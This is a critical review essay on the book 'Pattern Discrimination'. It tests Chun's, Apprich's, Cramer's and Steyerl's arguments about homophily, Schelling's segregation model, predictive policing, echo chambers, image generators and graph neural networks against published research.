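Chun's argument has four steps. First, sociologists observe that friends tend to be alike, a pattern called homophily. Modellers then take likeness as a starting assumption. In 2007, for example, Damon Centola and colleagues built a simulation in which neighbours with no cultural traits in common could drop their tie, and it produced "cultural niches". Companies build similar assumptions into software that groups each user with people who behaved alike, or that suggests friends of friends. Finally, researchers study data from these platforms and find homophily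 again.

One of Chun's sources supports the last step. Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis studied the Facebook pages of 1,640 students in 2010 and found that much apparent racial homophily had other causes, including people's tendency to return friendships and befriend friends' friends, which Facebook encourages.

The step from models to products is weaker. A recommendation program learns from clicks, so it does not need to assume that people like their own kind. If users responded better to people unlike themselves, it would recommend those. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg, whose textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010) is Chun's main target, do not strictly treat homophily as an axiom either. They call it a pervasive fact, but they also give a test that it can fail. If two groups make up shares p and q of a population, a fraction 2pq of random friendships will be between members of different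 groups, or half when the groups are equal in size. Only a clearly lower fraction counts as evidence of homophily.

### Schelling's model of segregation

Chun's central example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the textbook version, households of two types live on a grid with some empty squares. A household has up to eight neighbours and moves if fewer than t of them share its type.

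Suppose t = 4, so no household needs more than half of its eight neighbours to be its own type, and the types alternate like the colours of a chessboard. Away from the edges, every red household has four red neighbours at its corners and four blue ones at its sides, so everyone is content. Then one red household moves away. Its four red neighbours now have only three red neighbours each, so they want to leave. The empty square has four red and four blue neighbours, so either type would be content there. If a blue household takes it and the four red households leave, each square they vacate has five blue neighbours. Once blue households fill those squares too, all nine squares in the block are blue, and the red households just outside it have lost red neighbours as well.

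Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, did this by hand with 138 counters on 208 squares. His rule was that at least half of each counter's neighbours should be of its own type. At the start, 43 counters did not meet this rule, and the average share of like neighbours was 53 percent for one type and 46 percent for the other. Once every counter met it, the shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths.

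Chun says that an agent with t = 4 "would be happy as a minority". This is a slip, because four of eight neighbours is half, and Schelling notes that someone who counts himself then belongs to a majority of five in nine. Easley and Kleinberg make the remark about minorities when discussing t = 3, where an agent accepts five unlike neighbours. The slip barely affects Chun's argument, since the agents also separate at t = 3.

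Chun's main objection is that "there are no random initial conditions" in American cities. The model starts with people scattered at random and lets everyone move freely. It leaves out slavery, legal segregation and redlining, the refusal of mortgages in Black districts. It can also make white flight look like a harmless preference for one's own kind, whereas she argues that such love of the same is really hatred of others.

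Schelling anticipated part of Chun's objection. He says he omits organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and that his subject might rank below both in importance for civil rights and equity. His model shows that mild preferences could be enough to cause segregation, but it doesn't establish what caused it in Chicago or Detroit. The objection therefore applies to readers who treat a sufficient cause as the actual one. Chun's claim about hatred also goes further than the model supports, because households that seek their own type make the same moves as households that flee the other. Schelling warns that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns".

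A later result supports Chun more. In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012), Christina Brandt and colleagues proved that when households live along a line, the typical stretch of same-colour households stays short however long the line is. If the same holds in two dimensions, mild preferences would explain a patchwork of streets better than a city divided in two, and the larger divisions would need another cause, such as laws or lending practices.

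### The Chicago list and Chun's remedies

Chun calls networks performative, meaning that they help bring about what they describe. In *Reimagining Networks*, a New Inquiry interview, she gives the example of a lender who refuses credit because people "like you" failed to repay, and so changes the applicant's future. She contrasts this with climate models, which people use to prevent what the models predict.

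Chun's example in the book is the "heat list", the Chicago police list of likely killers and victims. In 2013 the department used records of joint arrests to choose the 426 people on it, and district commanders decided what to do about them. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and examined the city's homicide trend. Listed people were neither more nor less likely to become victims, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting (2.88 times as likely, in the figure Chun quotes). The homicide trend did not change. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads to close cases.

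If so, the list affected whom the police arrested, but this does not show that it caused any shootings. The officers may have caught people who had fired a gun, in which case the list did not bring about what it predicted. They may also have arrested innocent people because of the list, which is closer to what Chun means. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, or fully rule out that the listed people were more dangerous in ways the matching missed. Chun adds that the list may have led to more homicides, because people the police visited feared looking like informers, but the evaluation found no sign of this.

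The department later scored nearly 400,000 people. It stopped using the models in November 2019, according to the Chicago inspector general's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The inspector general criticized unreliable scores, poor training and the weight given to arrests that had not led to convictions.

Chun does not want to abandon network science. She proposes search engines that return the most diverse results instead of the most popular, and networks in which ties represent conflict instead of friendship. She is wrong to say that network scientists find it hard to conceive of conflict as a tie. Mathematicians have studied networks of friends and enemies since the 1950s, and Easley and Kleinberg devote a chapter to such networks.

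She also recommends *Parable of the Polygons* (2014), an online version of Schelling's model by Vi Hart and Nicky Case. Triangles and squares separate under a mild bias, and lowering the bias afterwards does not bring them back together. They mix only when each shape also moves away if nearly all its neighbours are like itself. This illustrates Chun's point that the effects of history persist after prejudice fades. But its remedy, like Schelling's explanation, relies only on individual preferences and leaves out mortgages and housing law.

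### Apprich on data, knowledge and paranoia

Apprich asks how the isolated groups that Chun describes affect people's sense of reality. He extends his weather-forecast example from data and information to knowledge. The temperatures that the expert reads off become knowledge only within a framework that the public accepts, as when people across a country watch the forecast every evening. Nobody holds the weather service liable for its mistakes, and people even share the habit of complaining about them.

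That framework belongs to what the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan called the symbolic order, the shared language and norms through which people make sense of reality. Apprich argues that newspapers and television sustained it by giving most citizens the same news at the same time. People suspected manipulation but still argued about the same reports. Social media show different stories to different groups, whose members confirm each other's opinions. He cites the false claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week, which did not hurt the people who made it when it was exposed, and the German far right's slogan "Lügenpresse" (lying press).

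Apprich concedes that fascism and McCarthyism also ignored facts, which is a serious problem for his account. He borrows the phrase "paranoid style" from the historian Richard Hofstadter, who published it in 1964, when three television networks dominated American news, so paranoid politics evidently did not need social media. It is also unclear whether paranoid politics has become more common. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (2022), Joseph Uscinski and colleagues compared polls on 46 conspiracy theories in the United States, with some polls going back half a century, and on six in Europe. They found no systematic increase.

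Apprich's most original claim is that paranoia is an attempt to repair a broken symbolic order. He bases it on the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad, who described the onset of schizophrenia in 1958 after studying soldiers in a military hospital. In Apprich's version, a delusion develops in three stages:

- **Trema**, a word for stage fright. The patient senses that something is going on but cannot tell what.
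- **Apophenia**, the stage from which Steyerl's term comes. Connections suddenly appear everywhere, with a feeling of triumph.
- **Anastrophe**. Everything now seems to revolve around the patient, and the delusion becomes fixed.

Apprich admits in a note that he has altered Conrad's scheme. Conrad's third stage was the apocalypse, and anastrophe operates in the transition from apophenia to that stage. Apprich says he prefers this turning point "for the sake of the argument", because he is interested in the creative potential of paranoia. But the patient's world falls apart in Conrad's apocalyptic stage, so Apprich has left out the part of the illness that least resembles repair.

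Apprich uses "paranoid thinking machine" for whatever fills the gap in the symbolic order with new meaning. He says it currently produces hate speech, and he wants people to turn it to other uses through art, media projects and collective action. He quotes the activist Kübra Gümüşay's call to organize love as well as hate. He does not explain how to tell a repair from a delusion, and he denies that any general criterion exists. By his description, an online conspiracy movement would also count as a successful repair, because it gives its members a shared story, a purpose and company.

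A clinical concept can suggest a claim about society without supporting it. Conrad's sequence recognizably describes someone who is uneasy about the news, finds a theory that explains everything, and can no longer be argued out of it. But psychiatrists usually do not class a belief as a delusion if the person's culture or subculture shares it, which excludes the collective beliefs that interest Apprich. He avoids this difficulty by redefining paranoia as radical insecurity "due to a disorder of the symbolic system". That makes his thesis circular, because a broken symbolic order then produces paranoia by definition.

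### Testing the echo chamber

Both essays assume that social media put people in echo chambers, where they mostly meet views they already hold. One of Apprich's sources suggests that Facebook's feed algorithm contributes little to this. He quotes *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), by Facebook researchers Lada Adamic, Eytan Bakshy and Solomon Messing, on how the feed selects what is relevant to each user, but he does not report their results. Among users who stated their politics, 29.5 percent of the hard news that friends shared came from the other side. The feed reduced this to 28.5 percent, and users' choices about what to click reduced it to 24.9 percent.

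Academics working with Meta ran the largest tests during the 2020 American election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that the median user got just over half of what they saw from like-minded sources, and about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters. They then cut such content by about a third for some of 23,000 consenting users over three months. The change had no measurable effect on dislike of the other party, extremity of views or belief in false claims. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and also found no effect on polarization.

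These results are evidence against the idea that like-minded posts make people more hostile, at least over a few months. They do not show whether a decade of such posts is harmless, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta temporarily changed its ranking during the study to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed.

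Another study in the project gives Apprich some support. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) examined the political news available to 208 million American Facebook users and found that a large body of it reached almost only conservatives. That body included most of the stories fact-checkers had rated false. Pages and groups contributed more to the separation than friends did, which fits Apprich's account of partial publics better than Chun's focus on friendship.

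Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found that changing users' feeds can change some of their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched users from a chronological to a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. The users' opinions on several issues moved to the right, but their dislike of the other party did not change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, and moved these up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days. Users who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The tone of posts therefore affected feelings towards the other party, whereas Nyhan and colleagues found no such effect for like-mindedness.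 This result supports the filters against abuse that Apprich offers as a stopgap, and it is better evidence than he has for the paranoid thinking machine.

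## Reviews of the book and its use in critical AI studies

Reviewers read the book as media theory and asked different questions from the researchers who ran those experiments. They mostly did not check its factual claims.

### Three reviews and two endorsements

The warmest review, Bozzi's *'Pattern Discrimination', by Apprich, Chun, Cramer & Steyerl*, appeared on the website of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*. Bozzi, then a doctoral student at the University of Salford, praised the book's brevity and its authors' distinct voices, and found their case against the "end of theory" convincing. The phrase comes from Chris Anderson, who argued in *Wired* in 2008 that researchers with enough data could rely on correlations and do without models.

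The book does answer Anderson. Chun mentions that one of the best predictors of the American stock market is which conference wins the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. This is almost certainly luck. If someone tries 20 unrelated predictors, each with a 5 percent chance of fitting the record by accident, the chance that at least one will fit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Ruling out the football results requires some idea of how stock markets work. That idea could come from ordinary economics, though, so the example supports using theory in general, not specifically the psychoanalysis and critical theory that Chun recommends a few pages earlier.

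Bozzi also found that the essays overlapped, and wanted separate chapters on artistic experiments, perhaps with Steyerl the filmmaker as a counterpoint to the theorists. The book does include some material of this kind. Cramer builds his argument around a performance piece, and Chun spends about two pages on Fox Harrell, who designs software that treats identity as more than an entry in a drop-down menu. Users of Harrell's *Chimeria: Gatekeeper* have to cope with stereotypes and find out how hard it is to pass as a member of another group. Harrell has also shown that the invented species in some computer games match racial stereotypes. But Chun only describes this work, and her argument doesn't depend on it, so Bozzi's complaint is largely justified.

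Bozzi wants theorists to work with artists, whereas Chun wants them to "work with network scientists to create new algorithms". An artwork can make people notice how a program classifies them, but someone has to build and test another way of classifying to find out whether it works better. None of the four essays has a network scientist as a co-author.

Ulrike Wirth, who taught film and media studies in Vienna, called the book slim but dense. In *Rezension zu Clemens Apprich/Wendy Hui Kyong Chun/Florian Cramer/Hito Steyerl* (2020), she praised the authors for criticizing network research from within instead of despairing of it. Her best observation, about Chun's essay, is that when software sorts people by behaviour, everyone has to think about identity politics, but the obvious targets for criticism disappear because there is no race column to object to.

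Wirth wrote that the main arguments recur and that the essays build on one another almost without friction. Like Bozzi, she overlooked some disagreements between them. Steyerl writes that "apophenia replaces paranoia" today, while Apprich devotes his essay to paranoia as the mark of the present. Cramer writes off much data analysis as "crap", while Chun warns against dismissing Big Data as hype or taking comfort in its failed predictions. This second disagreement affects whether readers worry more about systems that fail, as Cramer's view suggests, or systems that work, as Chun's does.

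Both reviewers also accepted the book's evidence without questioning it. Bozzi repeated Steyerl's mistaken account of how DeepDream's animals emerged from random noise, and Wirth repeated Chun's account of echo chambers without asking how common they are. A third review, *Fortschritt oder Mythos?* ("Progress or Myth?"), appeared on netzpolitik.org, a German news site about digital rights. It praised the book for revealing social effects that faith in progress and market logic usually hide, and highlighted Chun's point that a prediction can lead people to prevent what it predicts.

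The publisher also prints two endorsements, which are advertising rather than reviews. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale called the book "profound and provocative". Kate Crawford, of the AI Now Institute at New York University, wrote that it "reminds us what is at stake". Neither endorser says which of the book's arguments they accept. Crawford was also not an impartial reader, since Cramer quotes at length from her newspaper article on AI's "white guy problem" and Chun cites her work on privacy.

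### Two translations

Chun's essay probably reached German readers before the book appeared. The German media studies journal *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft* printed *Queerying Homophily* (2018), with a subtitle that means "patterns of network analysis", in the first of its two issues that year.

Cramer's essay spread more slowly. Beatriz Pimenta Velloso and Livia dos Santos translated it into Portuguese as *Hermenêutica de Crapularity* (2024) for *Arte & Ensaios*, an art journal in Rio de Janeiro. The journal's abstract describes it mainly as an essay about Fluxus and the *Counting Songs*.

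In Cramer's essay, which is about unacknowledged interpretation, the translators left "crapularity" in English and explained it in a note as a form of capital accumulation in which the accumulated paper turns to rubbish, as it did in the American subprime mortgage crisis. They do not mention there that the word is a joke on "singularity". The mortgage reading has some basis, since Cramer describes bad systems that people keep piling up, but it treats a joke about AI forecasts as a theory of finance. In another note, the translators say that Cramer's reference to the oracle at Delphi is a pun on Delphi, a programming tool, though nothing in his opening passage suggests it.

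### Chun on homophily and hatred

Chun has developed her essay the furthest. She returned with Albrecht and Kurgan to the archives of the 1954 friendship study, and made homophily a central theme of her book *Discriminating Data* (2021). In his review, *Big Bro*, the media theorist and programmer Alexander Galloway divides the book's argument into four stages. A program first correlates pieces of data, then discriminates by measuring people against a norm. Homophily belongs to this second stage. The program next authenticates the resulting groups, and finally people come to recognize themselves in them.

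The main addition is a history of correlation. Chun traces correlation and linear regression to Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed them while promoting eugenics. This is accurate but incomplete, since Adrien-Marie Legendre had already published least squares, the usual method of fitting a regression line, in 1805 for calculating the orbits of comets. The origins of a technique also can't show that its present uses are racist. Chun argues more convincingly, and without relying on Galton, that a program that learns from past records will tend to project past inequalities into the future.

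Galloway admires the book but calls it a moral tale. In his reading, Chun condemns technology companies first for ignoring differences between people and then for specifying them in minute detail. He says she contrasts both practices with a good kind of difference that she finds in marginalized lives, and he asks how to tell the good kind from the bad. He also points out that companies have long sold difference and rebellion, as Apple did in its 1984 Macintosh advertisement.

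The same objection applies to the remedies Chun proposed in 2018, as her own later work shows. In her essay, she suggested building networks whose ties represent conflict instead of friendship. In an interview with Sonja Solomun, *Polarization as the Technological Goal* (2023), she compares online groups to iron filings at the pole of a magnet, which repel each other but stay together because the opposite pole attracts them all. She says people who cannot stand one another can likewise form a group around a shared hatred. If so, conflict already holds some networks together, and designers who wanted more of it would have to know which kinds benefit people.

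The magnet metaphor develops an idea from the 2018 essay, where Chun wrote that hatred turns some people into "a common threat" and allows the rest to form strong bonds. A shared enemy explains angry online crowds better than similarity does, especially if their members also repel one another.

Chun says in the interview that polarization is "a technical goal not an error". The mechanism she describes supports a weaker claim. Platforms lack enough data about each person, so they group people who behave similarly and recommend what others in the group liked. The grouping is intentional, but political hostility between groups is at most a side effect, unless the company also rewards posts for the anger they cause. Chun adds that nobody thought the answer to Nazi propaganda was to repair the radio. This fits poorly with her earlier view that new algorithms were "a good place to start", although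 she still allows that technology can be part of a solution.

The Data Fluencies project at Chun's institute puts the 2018 call for collaboration into practice. It brings humanities scholars and data scientists together to study how misleading and discriminatory information spreads and to test ways of countering it. It also plans night schools and data centres run by communities, which come close to the mix of theory and practice that Bozzi wanted. In a later article, Chun extends the homophily argument to the first wave of COVID-19, when the wish to "contain others" shaped responses to the pandemic.

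### Steyerl's mean images

Steyerl moved from programs that recognize pictures to programs that make them. In "Mean Images" (*New Left Review*, 2023), she examined a portrait of herself made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. She called it a mean image because it was both unflattering and, in her view, a kind of statistical average. Like Chun, she discussed Galton, who had laid photographs of faces over one another to produce an image of an average criminal.

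Her description is half right. Engineers train such a generator by adding random noise to pictures and having a network, f, recover the originals. Suppose x is the original picture and y the noisy one. Training minimizes the average squared error, and the function that does this best is

f(y) = E[x | y]

which is the average of all the pictures that could lie behind y. If a smudge could be either a cat or a dog, the best guess is a blur of both. (Stable Diffusion estimates the noise and works on compressed pictures, but the principle is the same.) The program doesn't stop at that guess, however. It removes a little of the noise and guesses again, so the smudge gradually turns into one animal or the other. The finished picture is one possible case and not an average, which is why it looks sharp and Galton's composites look blurred.

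A version of Steyerl's complaint still holds. Users normally run these generators with a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, which makes the pictures more typical and less varied. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported a related effect in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023). For several occupations, Stable Diffusion exaggerated the imbalances of sex or race in American employment statistics. A true average would have reproduced those imbalances unchanged. Newer generators have replaced the version they tested.

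"Mean Images" also continues Steyerl's criticism of markets. The American magazine The Baffler (2025) quotes her statement that neural networks "mimic a market logic, in which reality is permanently at auction". The comparison has some basis, because a network that labels pictures divides a fixed total of probability among the possible labels. But training is closer to central planning than to an auction, because engineers choose the error to reduce and a single procedure adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

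The Baffler gives more concrete evidence of commercial influence. A widely used set of training images includes more than 155 million from Pinterest and 140 million from the shopping platform Shopify. Together they make up only about 5 percent of the set's 5.85 billion images, though many of the rest also come from commercial sites. "Mean Images" is now part of Steyerl's collection *Medium Hot*.

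### Cramer and Apprich

Cramer's 2018 essay was one of a series on the crapularity that began in 2016 and continued with "Crapularity aesthetics" in 2019. The introduction to *Postdigital* (2021), his interview with the education researcher Petar Jandrić, lists the series alongside his essays on the "postdigital", his word for a time when digital technology has lost its novelty and some of its appeal. The interview's full title calls the word "a term that sucks but is useful". Both "crapularity" and "postdigital" describe life with computers after people have stopped being impressed by the promises made about them. The two terms depend much less on AI's limitations than his forecasts do.

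Apprich began work on data and delusion before the book. His *Daten Wahn Sinn*, published in the *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft* in late 2017, cites Chun's essay from the forthcoming volume. He points out in a note that *Wahn*, the German for "delusion", shares a root with the English "win" and so can also be read as striving or gaining. This is an early form of his claim that paranoia repairs something. The etymology is correct, but the title plays on *Wahnsinn* (madness), whose first part comes from a different root meaning "lacking".

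Apprich then turned from the paranoia of users to machines. In *Secret Agents* (2018), he proposes a "psychoanalysis of things" instead of describing neural networks by analogy with the brain. *Die Maschine auf der Couch* ("The Machine on the Couch") discusses two early chatbots, ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist, and PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby gave PARRY rules and numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, and in a 1972 test psychiatrists could not reliably tell its transcripts from those of real patients. Apprich's objection to the brain analogy is reasonable, but it does not settle how well neural networks perform, because engineers judge them by their results and not by their resemblance to a brain.

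*AI and the Work of Patterns* (Schabacher, 2023) treats AI systems as media and discusses the formation of patterns separately from their detection. This distinction is useful because Steyerl tends to merge the two, as when she writes that separating signal from noise also creates patterns.

### Homophily in network research

Network researchers have studied several of Chun's questions in their own terms. She asked how search engines that favour diverse results would affect the tendency of popular sites to become more popular. Fariba Karimi and colleagues modelled part of this problem in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (2018). In their model, newcomers are more likely to link to people who already have many links, and an adjustable parameter sets how strongly they prefer their own group. When that preference is strong, members of a minority end up with fewer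 links than their share of the population would suggest, so a ranking by popularity hides them. When newcomers prefer the other group, the minority gains links. This supports Chun's worry about popularity rankings, but Karimi and colleagues treat homophily as a variable rather than an axiom.

Chun also criticizes network scientists for turning race and gender into fixed labels. *Networks Beyond Categories* (2025), in *Sociological Methods & Research*, addresses this criticism for gender with a computational approach to homophily that goes beyond categories.

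The best technical support for Chun's argument comes from machine learning. Graph neural networks classify the members of a network, and a common design averages each member's data with its neighbours' data. This helps when neighbours are alike but can reduce accuracy when they are not. In *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Jiong Zhu and colleagues tested the design on 183 web pages from a Texas computer science department, where only 11 percent of links joined pages of the same type. It classified about 59 percent of the pages correctly, while a simpler network that ignored the links got about 82 percent right. Zhu and colleagues reached about 85 percent by keeping each page's own data separate from its neighbours' data. In this case, homophily was an assumption in the software, as Chun had argued, and engineers could measure the loss of accuracy it caused and largely reverse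 it.

They gave dating networks as an everyday example of where the assumption of homophily fails, since most people there seek the opposite sex. Chun had made the same point when she wrote that homophily makes heterosexuality an anomaly. Yao Ma and colleagues later showed, in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2022), that even the common graph neural network design can work on such networks if members of each group have similar neighbours. If nearly all the men are linked to women and nearly all the women to men, averaging over neighbours swaps the two groups' data but leaves the groups easy to tell apart.
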